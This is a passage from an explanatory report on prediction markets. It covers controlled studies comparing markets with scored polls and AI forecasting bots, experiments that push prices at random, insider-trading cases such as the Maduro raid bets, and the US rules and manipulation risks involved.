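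The studies can also score only contracts that people traded. Half of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data had 47 trades or fewer, and Le dropped those with fewer than ten. The studies leave out questions that no exchange lists, including many that a government or a hospital would most like answered. The House districts are probably a better guide than the presidential race to how a market would do on those questions, and the poll-based model beat the market in those districts.

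## Controlled experiments: markets, polls and artificial trades

Records of real markets can't show what betting itself contributes, because traders differ from the people who answer polls and have often read the polls first. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to bet or to state a probability. In principle, a poll can do much of what a market does by scoring each person's forecasts and giving more weight to people with good scores.

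### Markets against scored polls

The first large test took place in a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, which also funded DAGGRE. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) covers two seasons of the tournament, with more than 2,400 people and 261 geopolitical events. The researchers randomly assigned people either to trade contracts with one another for play money or to state probabilities, alone or in teams of up to 15 that could share information. They ranked the traders by earnings and the others by Brier score.

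In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the average for its usual errors. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long-running questions. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the researchers had removed the top 2 per cent of earlier forecasters, known as superforecasters, so the lead didn't depend on them.

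Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) made a closer comparison in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* by asking 535 traders in the tournament's market to state their own probability each time they placed an order. Prices and stated beliefs therefore came from the same people, looking at the same screen. The table gives the results for 113 yes-or-no questions. These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5, double the figure on the scale used earlier.

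| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Newest fifth of the beliefs only | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight for people with good records | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Average of the market price and the line above | 0.210 |

The last adjustment to the beliefs raises the odds to a power, as Le's correction for political prices does. The researchers used a power of 2, which turns an average of 70 per cent into 84 per cent. The reason is that ten people who each have a different reason for thinking an event 70 per cent likely together have more evidence than any one of them.

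The adjusted beliefs gave the right answer a probability of 67.6 per cent, compared with 66.3 for the price, a difference that could easily be chance. The average of beliefs and prices, however, beat prices alone by a statistically significant margin and did better on 85 per cent of the questions. Traders evidently knew things that their trades had not put into the price.

Beliefs did better in the first half of a question's life, scoring 0.232 against 0.271 for prices, while prices did slightly better in the second half. Early prices did worse mainly because they separated likely events from unlikely ones less well, and poor calibration accounted for only a small part of the gap. A reluctance to tie up play money doesn't seem to explain the early difference.

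### Choosing the forecasters

The market that lost in the 2017 study was an ordinary exchange, where nobody can trade until somebody else posts an offer. In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared this design with Hanson's, in which a computer always has an offer open. They randomly divided more than 1,300 people between the two. Over 147 questions, Hanson's design scored 0.211 and the exchange 0.245 (lower is better). The exchange did worst on questions with few traders.

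The following season, they ran Hanson's market against team polls on 136 questions. They also kept superforecasters separate from everyone else.

| | Superforecasters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |
| Combined team polls | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |

Who made the forecasts mattered about three times as much as whether they used markets or polls. The difference between markets and polls was too small to rule out chance. Pushing the superforecasters' market prices away from 50 per cent, as the researchers already did with the polls, would have removed most of that gap. Two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, were more accurate than the combined forecasts of the 430 ordinary team members.

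That is a serious problem for the idea that good forecasts need a big crowd. Finding these people took large tournaments over several years, but they were fairly cheap once found. The 139 in the polls could each earn at most $350 in gift certificates per season, or about $49,000 in total, on top of staff costs and travel to workshops. They received the certificates for taking part, regardless of accuracy, so their incentive to be right was mostly status.

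Polls also measured skill more consistently. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between a person's ranks in consecutive seasons was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can greatly raise or lower a person's rank. Still, people who reached the top 2 per cent by trading did as well in later polls as those who had reached it by polling.

The results may not hold for a random sample of the public, because the volunteers all had degrees, at least 80 per cent were men, and they had taken about two hours of tests to get in. The results also may not hold for questions about the next decade, because half of the questions asked lasted 82 days or less. The markets were small too, and professionals with millions at stake might have done better than either group.

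### Does the money have to be real?

In 2004, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a play-money exchange with a real-money one on American football games and found them about equally accurate. They concluded that what mattered seemed to be "a motivated and knowledgeable community of traders" (quoted in Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). Other research found that real money improved accuracy on events outside sport, according to *Crowds Believe in You*.

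Football suits play-money markets because fans follow it without being paid. As Dana and colleagues point out, betting odds are also easy to find, so a play-money trader can do well by copying them. Real money probably matters more when the evidence is expensive or dull to collect, since few people would spend a week studying a state wage rule for a place on a leaderboard.

Play money can also be worth something. Manifold's users could turn 100 units of its currency into a dollar for charity. In the week after the site announced in April 2024 that it would cut this rate to a tenth, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold. So Manifold's record, which Rasooly and Rozzi judge comparable to that of traditional exchanges, is evidence of what people can do with weak financial rewards, rather than with none. Users could lose what they had paid for the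 currency, but the site didn't need large losses to attract traders.

### Prices pushed at random

Rasooly and Rozzi also used Manifold to test how well a market corrects a price that has moved for no reason. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they took 817 markets and decided at random whether to buy enough Yes contracts to raise the price by five percentage points, buy enough No contracts to lower it by five, or leave it alone. They then tracked the gap in price between the markets where they had raised it and those where they had lowered it.

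| Time after the trade | Gap |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| One week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders had undone only 44 per cent of the shift after two months, mostly in the first week. Earlier researchers had expected such effects to vanish quickly. In a 1998 study at racetracks, Colin Camerer placed bets on particular horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the odds returned to normal within about 20 minutes.

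Busier markets undid more of the shift. After a week, markets with an above-median number of traders had undone 33 per cent of it, and the rest 17 per cent. Markets with a matching question on Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts, had undone 47 per cent, and those without one 23 per cent. Both differences are only weakly significant. The clearest difference was in recent activity. Markets that had traded more in the previous day undid about half of the shift, and quieter ones about a fifth. Since the researchers didn't assign these features at random, something else about the markets could explain the differences.

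Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations suggest why traders only partly reverse an artificial price change. In one, 11 cautious traders hold beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and an outsider pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents. Because each trader risks only part of their money, they undo only about 40 per cent of the shift before the price settles. They undo less if they also treat the new price as evidence and revise their beliefs towards it. A second source of forecasts, such as Metaculus, gives them a reason not to revise their beliefs towards the price.

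The trades did little damage to accuracy. If a price was right, moving it by five points adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to its expected Brier score on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Good Judgment's reported lead over Polymarket in the 2026 Senate races was about six times as large. But Rasooly and Rozzi made only one trade in each market, and someone who wanted to mislead people could keep buying, as real manipulators have tried to do.

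The stakes were also tiny. The researchers left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move, and the average market had 27 traders. They repeated the test on 110 Manifold markets that paid out in a currency redeemable for dollars, moving prices by four points at an average cost of about $16. Traders again corrected part of the shift, but a gap remained six days later. It isn't safe to apply these percentages to a presidential contract with $100 million behind it, because both moving the price and moving it back would cost far more.

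### People against machines

On Metaculus, people and AI systems submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, without betting. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), AI systems were first, fourth and fifth in the site's summer contest, the Metaculus Cup, by 20 August 2026. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

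Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. It combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
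| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The score is based on the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave that outcome 50 per cent, a 20-point lead means the professionals gave it about 61 per cent, and a 0.26-point lead means they gave it 50.1 per cent.

The summer result is a statistical tie, but either team could have a modest lead. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, which rules out a lead of 20 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the 99 questions, but the bots often won by more when they won, according to Metaculus.

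As with people, selecting forecasters mattered more than adding more of them. A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals. The best bots are also more complex than a chatbot given a question. The spring winner ran several news searches and AI models for each question and combined the results. The simpler bots that Metaculus builds for comparison finished 37th in the Cup in summer 2025 and 33rd in spring 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

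### Whether good probabilities need mass betting

Bots can forecast cheaply without anyone losing a bet, which weakens one defence of prediction markets, that the public's losses pay for good forecasts. Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes for its spring contest, which drew 111 outside bots and had 297 scored questions, so the prizes came to about $170 a question. Entrants also paid for their own computing and development, but Kalshi and its rivals collected more than 10,000 times the prize money in fees in October alone. Bots will also answer questions that gamblers neglect.

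It is less clear that machines could do this well without markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported a result much like Wilson's on another test. But ForecastBench takes some of its questions from markets and shows forecasters the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on the test reliably beat the price they had been given, and 442 did worse. Gu and colleagues did find three leading models more accurate than market prices, so the evidence is mixed. Still, some of the machines' accuracy on ForecastBench may come from the bettors whose trades set those prices.

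Markets may also keep an advantage in speed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 1,367 events from prediction markets and found the models slower than traders to take in news as the outcome approached. Those models are now old, and newer ones may have closed the gap. Among Dana's traders, prices similarly became more accurate than stated beliefs near the end. The polls were more accurate earlier, when a forecast is usually more useful to someone with a decision to make.

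Even if betting does produce better prices, it may not need millions of customers to do so. Professionals and AI systems could trade with each other in a market like Hanson's, with a sponsor covering the losses. That would work best for questions whose evidence is public, since polls and bots don't have access to what only insiders know.

The bots' record is also short, because the spring questions all settled by May. Nobody yet knows how well bots, professionals or bettors can forecast events ten years away. Researchers could measure much more quickly how much the bots' forecasts depend on market prices, by giving the same models the same questions with and without the prices.

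## Incident reports: insiders, manipulation and bets that affect events

People can make money in a prediction market from knowledge that nobody else has and that bots can't get from public evidence. Some of these people have promised to keep the knowledge secret, and some can change the outcome they are betting on.

### Who would be at the Super Bowl

In February 2026, Kalshi listed contracts on which celebrities would attend the Super Bowl. Traders at first gave Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, about a 70 per cent chance of attending. The Yes price then fell to about 30 cents, and on 9 February Kalshi settled the contract as No. People had traded 888,006 contracts in the preceding week, according to Bartlett and O'Hara. Those contracts could have paid out at most $888,006, so any insiders together made less than that.

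The Wall Street Journal's *Is This Insider Information?* (2026) traces some of the betting to a University of Miami fraternity whose members included Bezos's stepson. Bartlett and O'Hara write that he mentioned his family's plans at a fraternity event. But Blockport's *College Super Bowl rumors trigger Kalshi insider reviews* reports that the students who bet attributed the tip to him without having heard it from him directly. The fall in price is on record, but the account of how the tip spread relies on what traders told reporters.

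Kalshi reviewed the trading, though it says it doesn't comment on investigations. According to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*, the CFTC warned exchanges in September that contracts on whether a person will attend an event or say certain words carry a heightened risk of manipulation, which exchanges must address before listing them.

Another student rumour, that the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend, was false. Trading in the contract on his attendance exceeded $24 million, more than for the 31 other celebrities and politicians combined, according to ESPN figures in BroBible's *Mark Wahlberg’s Daughter Allegedly Influenced $24M Worth Of Super Bowl LX Bets*. Anyone who bought Yes because of the rumour and held the contract until it settled lost their whole stake.

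### The raid in Caracas

Before dawn on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Polymarket had listed contracts on whether he would be out of power by 31 January and whether US forces would be in the country by then.

Prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who helped plan the raid, opened an account on 26 December and made about 13 bets, all on Yes. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, he staked $33,034 and made a profit of $409,881, so he paid about 7 cents for each dollar he collected. Prosecutors say he withdrew most of the money that day and sent most of it to a foreign crypto vault. Three days later he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming to have lost access to his email.

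Polymarket flagged the bets to the government. On 23 April prosecutors unsealed five charges, and the CFTC sued him the same day. The prosecution appears to be the first US criminal case over insider trading in event contracts, according to K&L Gates.

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial opened on 8 December. His lawyer told the jury that he used no secret information and that nobody had yet given the order to seize Maduro when Van Dyke bet, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026). Even if no order had been given, someone planning a raid knows far more about its chances than the public does. The jury will have to decide what he knew and whether he used it.

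Much of the case could also depend on whether these contracts are legally "swaps". Three of the five charges and the CFTC's whole lawsuit assume that they are, according to the law firm Sidley (2026). The federal statute defines swaps broadly, and a contract whose payment depends on whether an event occurs can qualify. Some courts have added that the event must be inherently tied to economic consequences. Prosecutors reply that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The court left the question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

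### Penalties and charges

Kalshi has finished a much smaller case, against a YouTube channel's editor who traded contracts on how the channel's videos would perform. Kalshi's surveillance system flagged the account because it kept winning on outcomes that market prices had implied were unlikely. Kalshi concluded that the editor had probably seen the videos before their release.

| Trader | Advantage, proved or alleged | Gain | Result |
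|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube editor (Kalshi) | Early access to videos | $5,398 | Repaid the gain, $15,000 penalty, two-year suspension |
| Three candidates for Congress (Kalshi) | Traded on their own elections | – | Fines from $539 to over $6,200, five-year bans |
| Google engineer (Polymarket) | Allegedly, internal search data | About $1.2 million | Criminal charges and a CFTC lawsuit in May 2026 |
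| Van Dyke (Polymarket) | Allegedly, classified plans | $409,881 | On trial |

The editor's penalty is fairly mild. Someone who would gain $5,398 if undetected and lose $15,000 if caught profits on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeds about 26 per cent. The suspension adds a little to the deterrent, and the risk of prosecution could add a great deal.

A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on companies that the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

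### How often it happens

These cases show that insiders can bet and that exchanges sometimes catch them. They don't show how common insider betting is, because the known cases are the ones somebody noticed. Van Dyke allegedly bet a large sum on unlikely outcomes through a new account, but an insider who placed small bets through a friend might never attract attention.

Kalshi said in February that it had opened more than 200 investigations since it launched event contracts, and that over a dozen had become active cases. Those numbers depend on both how hard Kalshi looks and how many people cheat.

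Researchers can instead search for suspicious profits. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a 2026 study by Mitts and Ofir, who screened more than 210,000 suspicious pairs of accounts and markets and estimated about $143 million in abnormal profits. That total could include profits from lucky guesses and good research, and it could leave out those of insiders who bet cautiously, so actual insider profits could be higher or lower.

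A high win rate can also mislead, because the prices an account paid matter more than how often it won. One Polymarket account got 17 of 18 bets on the Super Bowl halftime show right, according to Michigan Public (2026). If every bet had been a coin flip, the chance of doing at least that well would have been about 1 in 13,800. If every bet had been on a favourite with a 90 per cent chance of winning, the chance would have been 45 per cent.

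### For and against letting insiders bet

Insiders make prices more accurate, and a ban on insider trading keeps out some of the best-informed traders. When the Bezos price fell from 70 to 30 cents, the forecast's Brier score improved from 0.49 to 0.09.

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The Maduro bets partly support him, since reporters and social media users spotted the unusual trading within days. They could do so because Polymarket's offshore exchange publishes each account's trades, but Kalshi doesn't, so outsiders have to rely on Kalshi's own surveillance.

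The main objection to insider trading is that insiders' profits come from other customers. Makers who lose to insiders may also charge everyone more, which could drive ordinary customers away. In a 1991 model by the economist Hyun Song Shin, cited by Bartlett and O'Hara, a bookmaker who faces too many insiders closes. Kalshi's makers have stayed because takers overpay for Yes contracts by enough to cover what the makers lose to better-informed traders.

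The value of the extra accuracy depends on the question. Few people needed an accurate forecast of Bezos's weekend, and an accurate price on the raid would have been most useful to Maduro. The case for letting insiders trade is stronger when an institution hides something the public ought to know, such as a failed safety test, but protecting whistleblowers could bring out the same information without insiders taking money from other traders.

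Betting also gives people a reason to change events. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman, warned that officials who bet have a "perverse incentive" to push for policies that pay them, according to Ma. In July the CFTC settled charges against George Santos, a former congressman, over manipulative activity in a contract on an event he controlled. The Wall Street Journal asked in April whether a trader had tampered with a temperature reading to win on Polymarket.

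Trading on research doesn't create this problem. A trader who works out from public flight records that Bezos is staying at home makes the price more accurate and takes money from less careful customers, as an insider would, but has broken no promise and can't change Bezos's plans. The rules mostly follow that distinction.

### The rules now in force

Federal law bans any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with a swap, a futures contract or the sale of a commodity, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. The CFTC applies the ban, through Rule 180.1, to people who trade on confidential information in breach of a duty of trust. The rule is narrower than the general ban on trading on nonpublic information that Michigan Public describes. The editor owed a duty to the channel, but it is much less clear whether a student who heard a rumour at a party owed one to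 anybody.

Federal employees, including soldiers, face a stricter provision under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026), it bars them from using certain nonpublic information they learned through their jobs if it could affect a price. Lawyers call it the "Eddie Murphy rule", after the film *Trading Places*, in which Murphy's character profits from a stolen government crop report. In April 2026 the Senate adopted a rule that bans senators and their staff from all trading on prediction markets. By late August the House had not approved a similar ban.

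Licensed exchanges must also police their customers. In advisories in February and March, the CFTC reminded them to monitor trading and enforce their rulebooks. Kalshi's rules bar people from trading any contract whose outcome they can influence, directly or indirectly. The CFTC's draft rule would also count it against a sports contract if the result depended on an injury or a referee's decision, which one person might be able to arrange.

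The reach of the federal rules depends on the same dispute over swaps as the Van Dyke case. Lawyers at Debevoise warn in Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* that if courts hold that sports contracts aren't swaps, the states would gain power over them, and the CFTC could lose its clearest basis for punishing insiders who trade them.

### Buying a headline

Someone might also trade at a loss to make an outcome look more likely. K&L Gates summarizes press reports of attempts to influence how people saw elections, wars and climate events, but doesn't name any traders or give amounts. Motive is hard to prove because a person who buys for publicity makes the same trades as one who is too optimistic.

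The clearest documented case involved a small sum. In May 2025, videos appeared on social media that seemed to show a candidate for governor of California trading on his own candidacy. Kalshi contacted him the same day, and he admitted that the trades were improper. Kalshi froze his account, took back $246.36, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years. The CFTC later said he might have broken the federal ban on manipulation. Filming the trades suggests he wanted attention more than profit, and there is no sign that he moved the price.

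A richer campaign could buy more. Suppose a candidate has a 20 per cent chance, and supporters buy 100,000 Yes contracts at an average of 28 cents, pushing the price to 35 cents. They pay $28,000 and get back $20,000 on average, so the publicity costs about $8,000. The traders who sell to them earn that $8,000 on average, which gives others a reason to sell and push the price back down. But on Manifold, traders had undone less than half of the randomly chosen price shifts after two months.

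### When a price changes what people do

Nechepurenko argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a published price can affect the event it forecasts. Many donors may privately doubt a candidate but still give because they don't know whether others share their doubts. A market price can let them act together without speaking to one another, because each knows that the others can see the same number. Nechepurenko expects donors, party leaders and journalists to respond more than voters.

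Suppose the candidate's chance is 20 per cent without large donations and 40 per cent with them, and donors give only when the price is above 30 cents. Prices of 20 and 40 cents would both be accurate, because donors would stay away at the lower price and give at the higher one. If the supporters' purchases set off the donations, the contracts they bought at 28 cents would be worth 40 cents, and they would gain $12,000 on average instead of losing $8,000. Checking calibration wouldn't reveal this, since candidates priced at 20 cents would win 20 per cent of the time and those priced at 40 cents would win 40 per cent.

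A price can also make its own forecast wrong. Suppose a favourite has a 90 per cent chance of winning when the price is below 80 cents, but only a 70 per cent chance when it is above 80 because supporters stay at home. Any price below 80 cents is then too low, and any price above it is too high. Nechepurenko mentions Brexit as a possible example, since betting odds gave Remain about a 75 per cent chance on the day of the vote, but accepts that the odds may simply have been wrong.

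Nechepurenko's main example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 election. Polymarket's price for it rose from about 19 per cent before the June debate to about 50 per cent the next day, and Biden withdrew in July. Nechepurenko doesn't claim that the market caused the withdrawal. Donors and party leaders had also watched the debate.

To judge which price moves people might act on, he proposes an index:

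index = persistence × (1 − balance) × (1 − concentration).

Persistence is above 1 if price changes build on one another and below 1 if they reverse. Balance is 1 when buying equals selling, and concentration is close to 1 when a few traders dominate. The index is therefore high when a move lasts, most traders agree on its direction, and many of them take part. The table shows the index for Trump's price on Polymarket in 2024.

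| Event | Change at once | Change after four hours | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| June debate | +11.1 cents | +2.0 cents | 0.15 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | +10.9 cents | +10.9 cents | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 cents | −2.0 cents | 0.22 |

These scores are rough, because Nechepurenko judged balance from written descriptions and assumed similar concentration for all three events. He also uses the debate's low score to conclude that the jump in the withdrawal odds was a weak signal, but that score comes from the price of a different contract, Trump's. The index covers only trading, not what donors or journalists did.

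He is more persuasive about timing. Journalists cited the market most between June and August 2024, when trading was thin and a small order could move the price furthest. Moving the price to get a headline would therefore have been cheapest then. Kyla Scanlon, writing in the New York Times, suggested that exchanges disclose when a single trader is moving a market, which would help readers discount such moves.

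Nechepurenko accepts that the size of any effect on behaviour is unknown. Measuring it would require something that moves a price without changing the candidate's real prospects. Rasooly and Rozzi's random trades did that on Manifold, but no donors were watching those prices.
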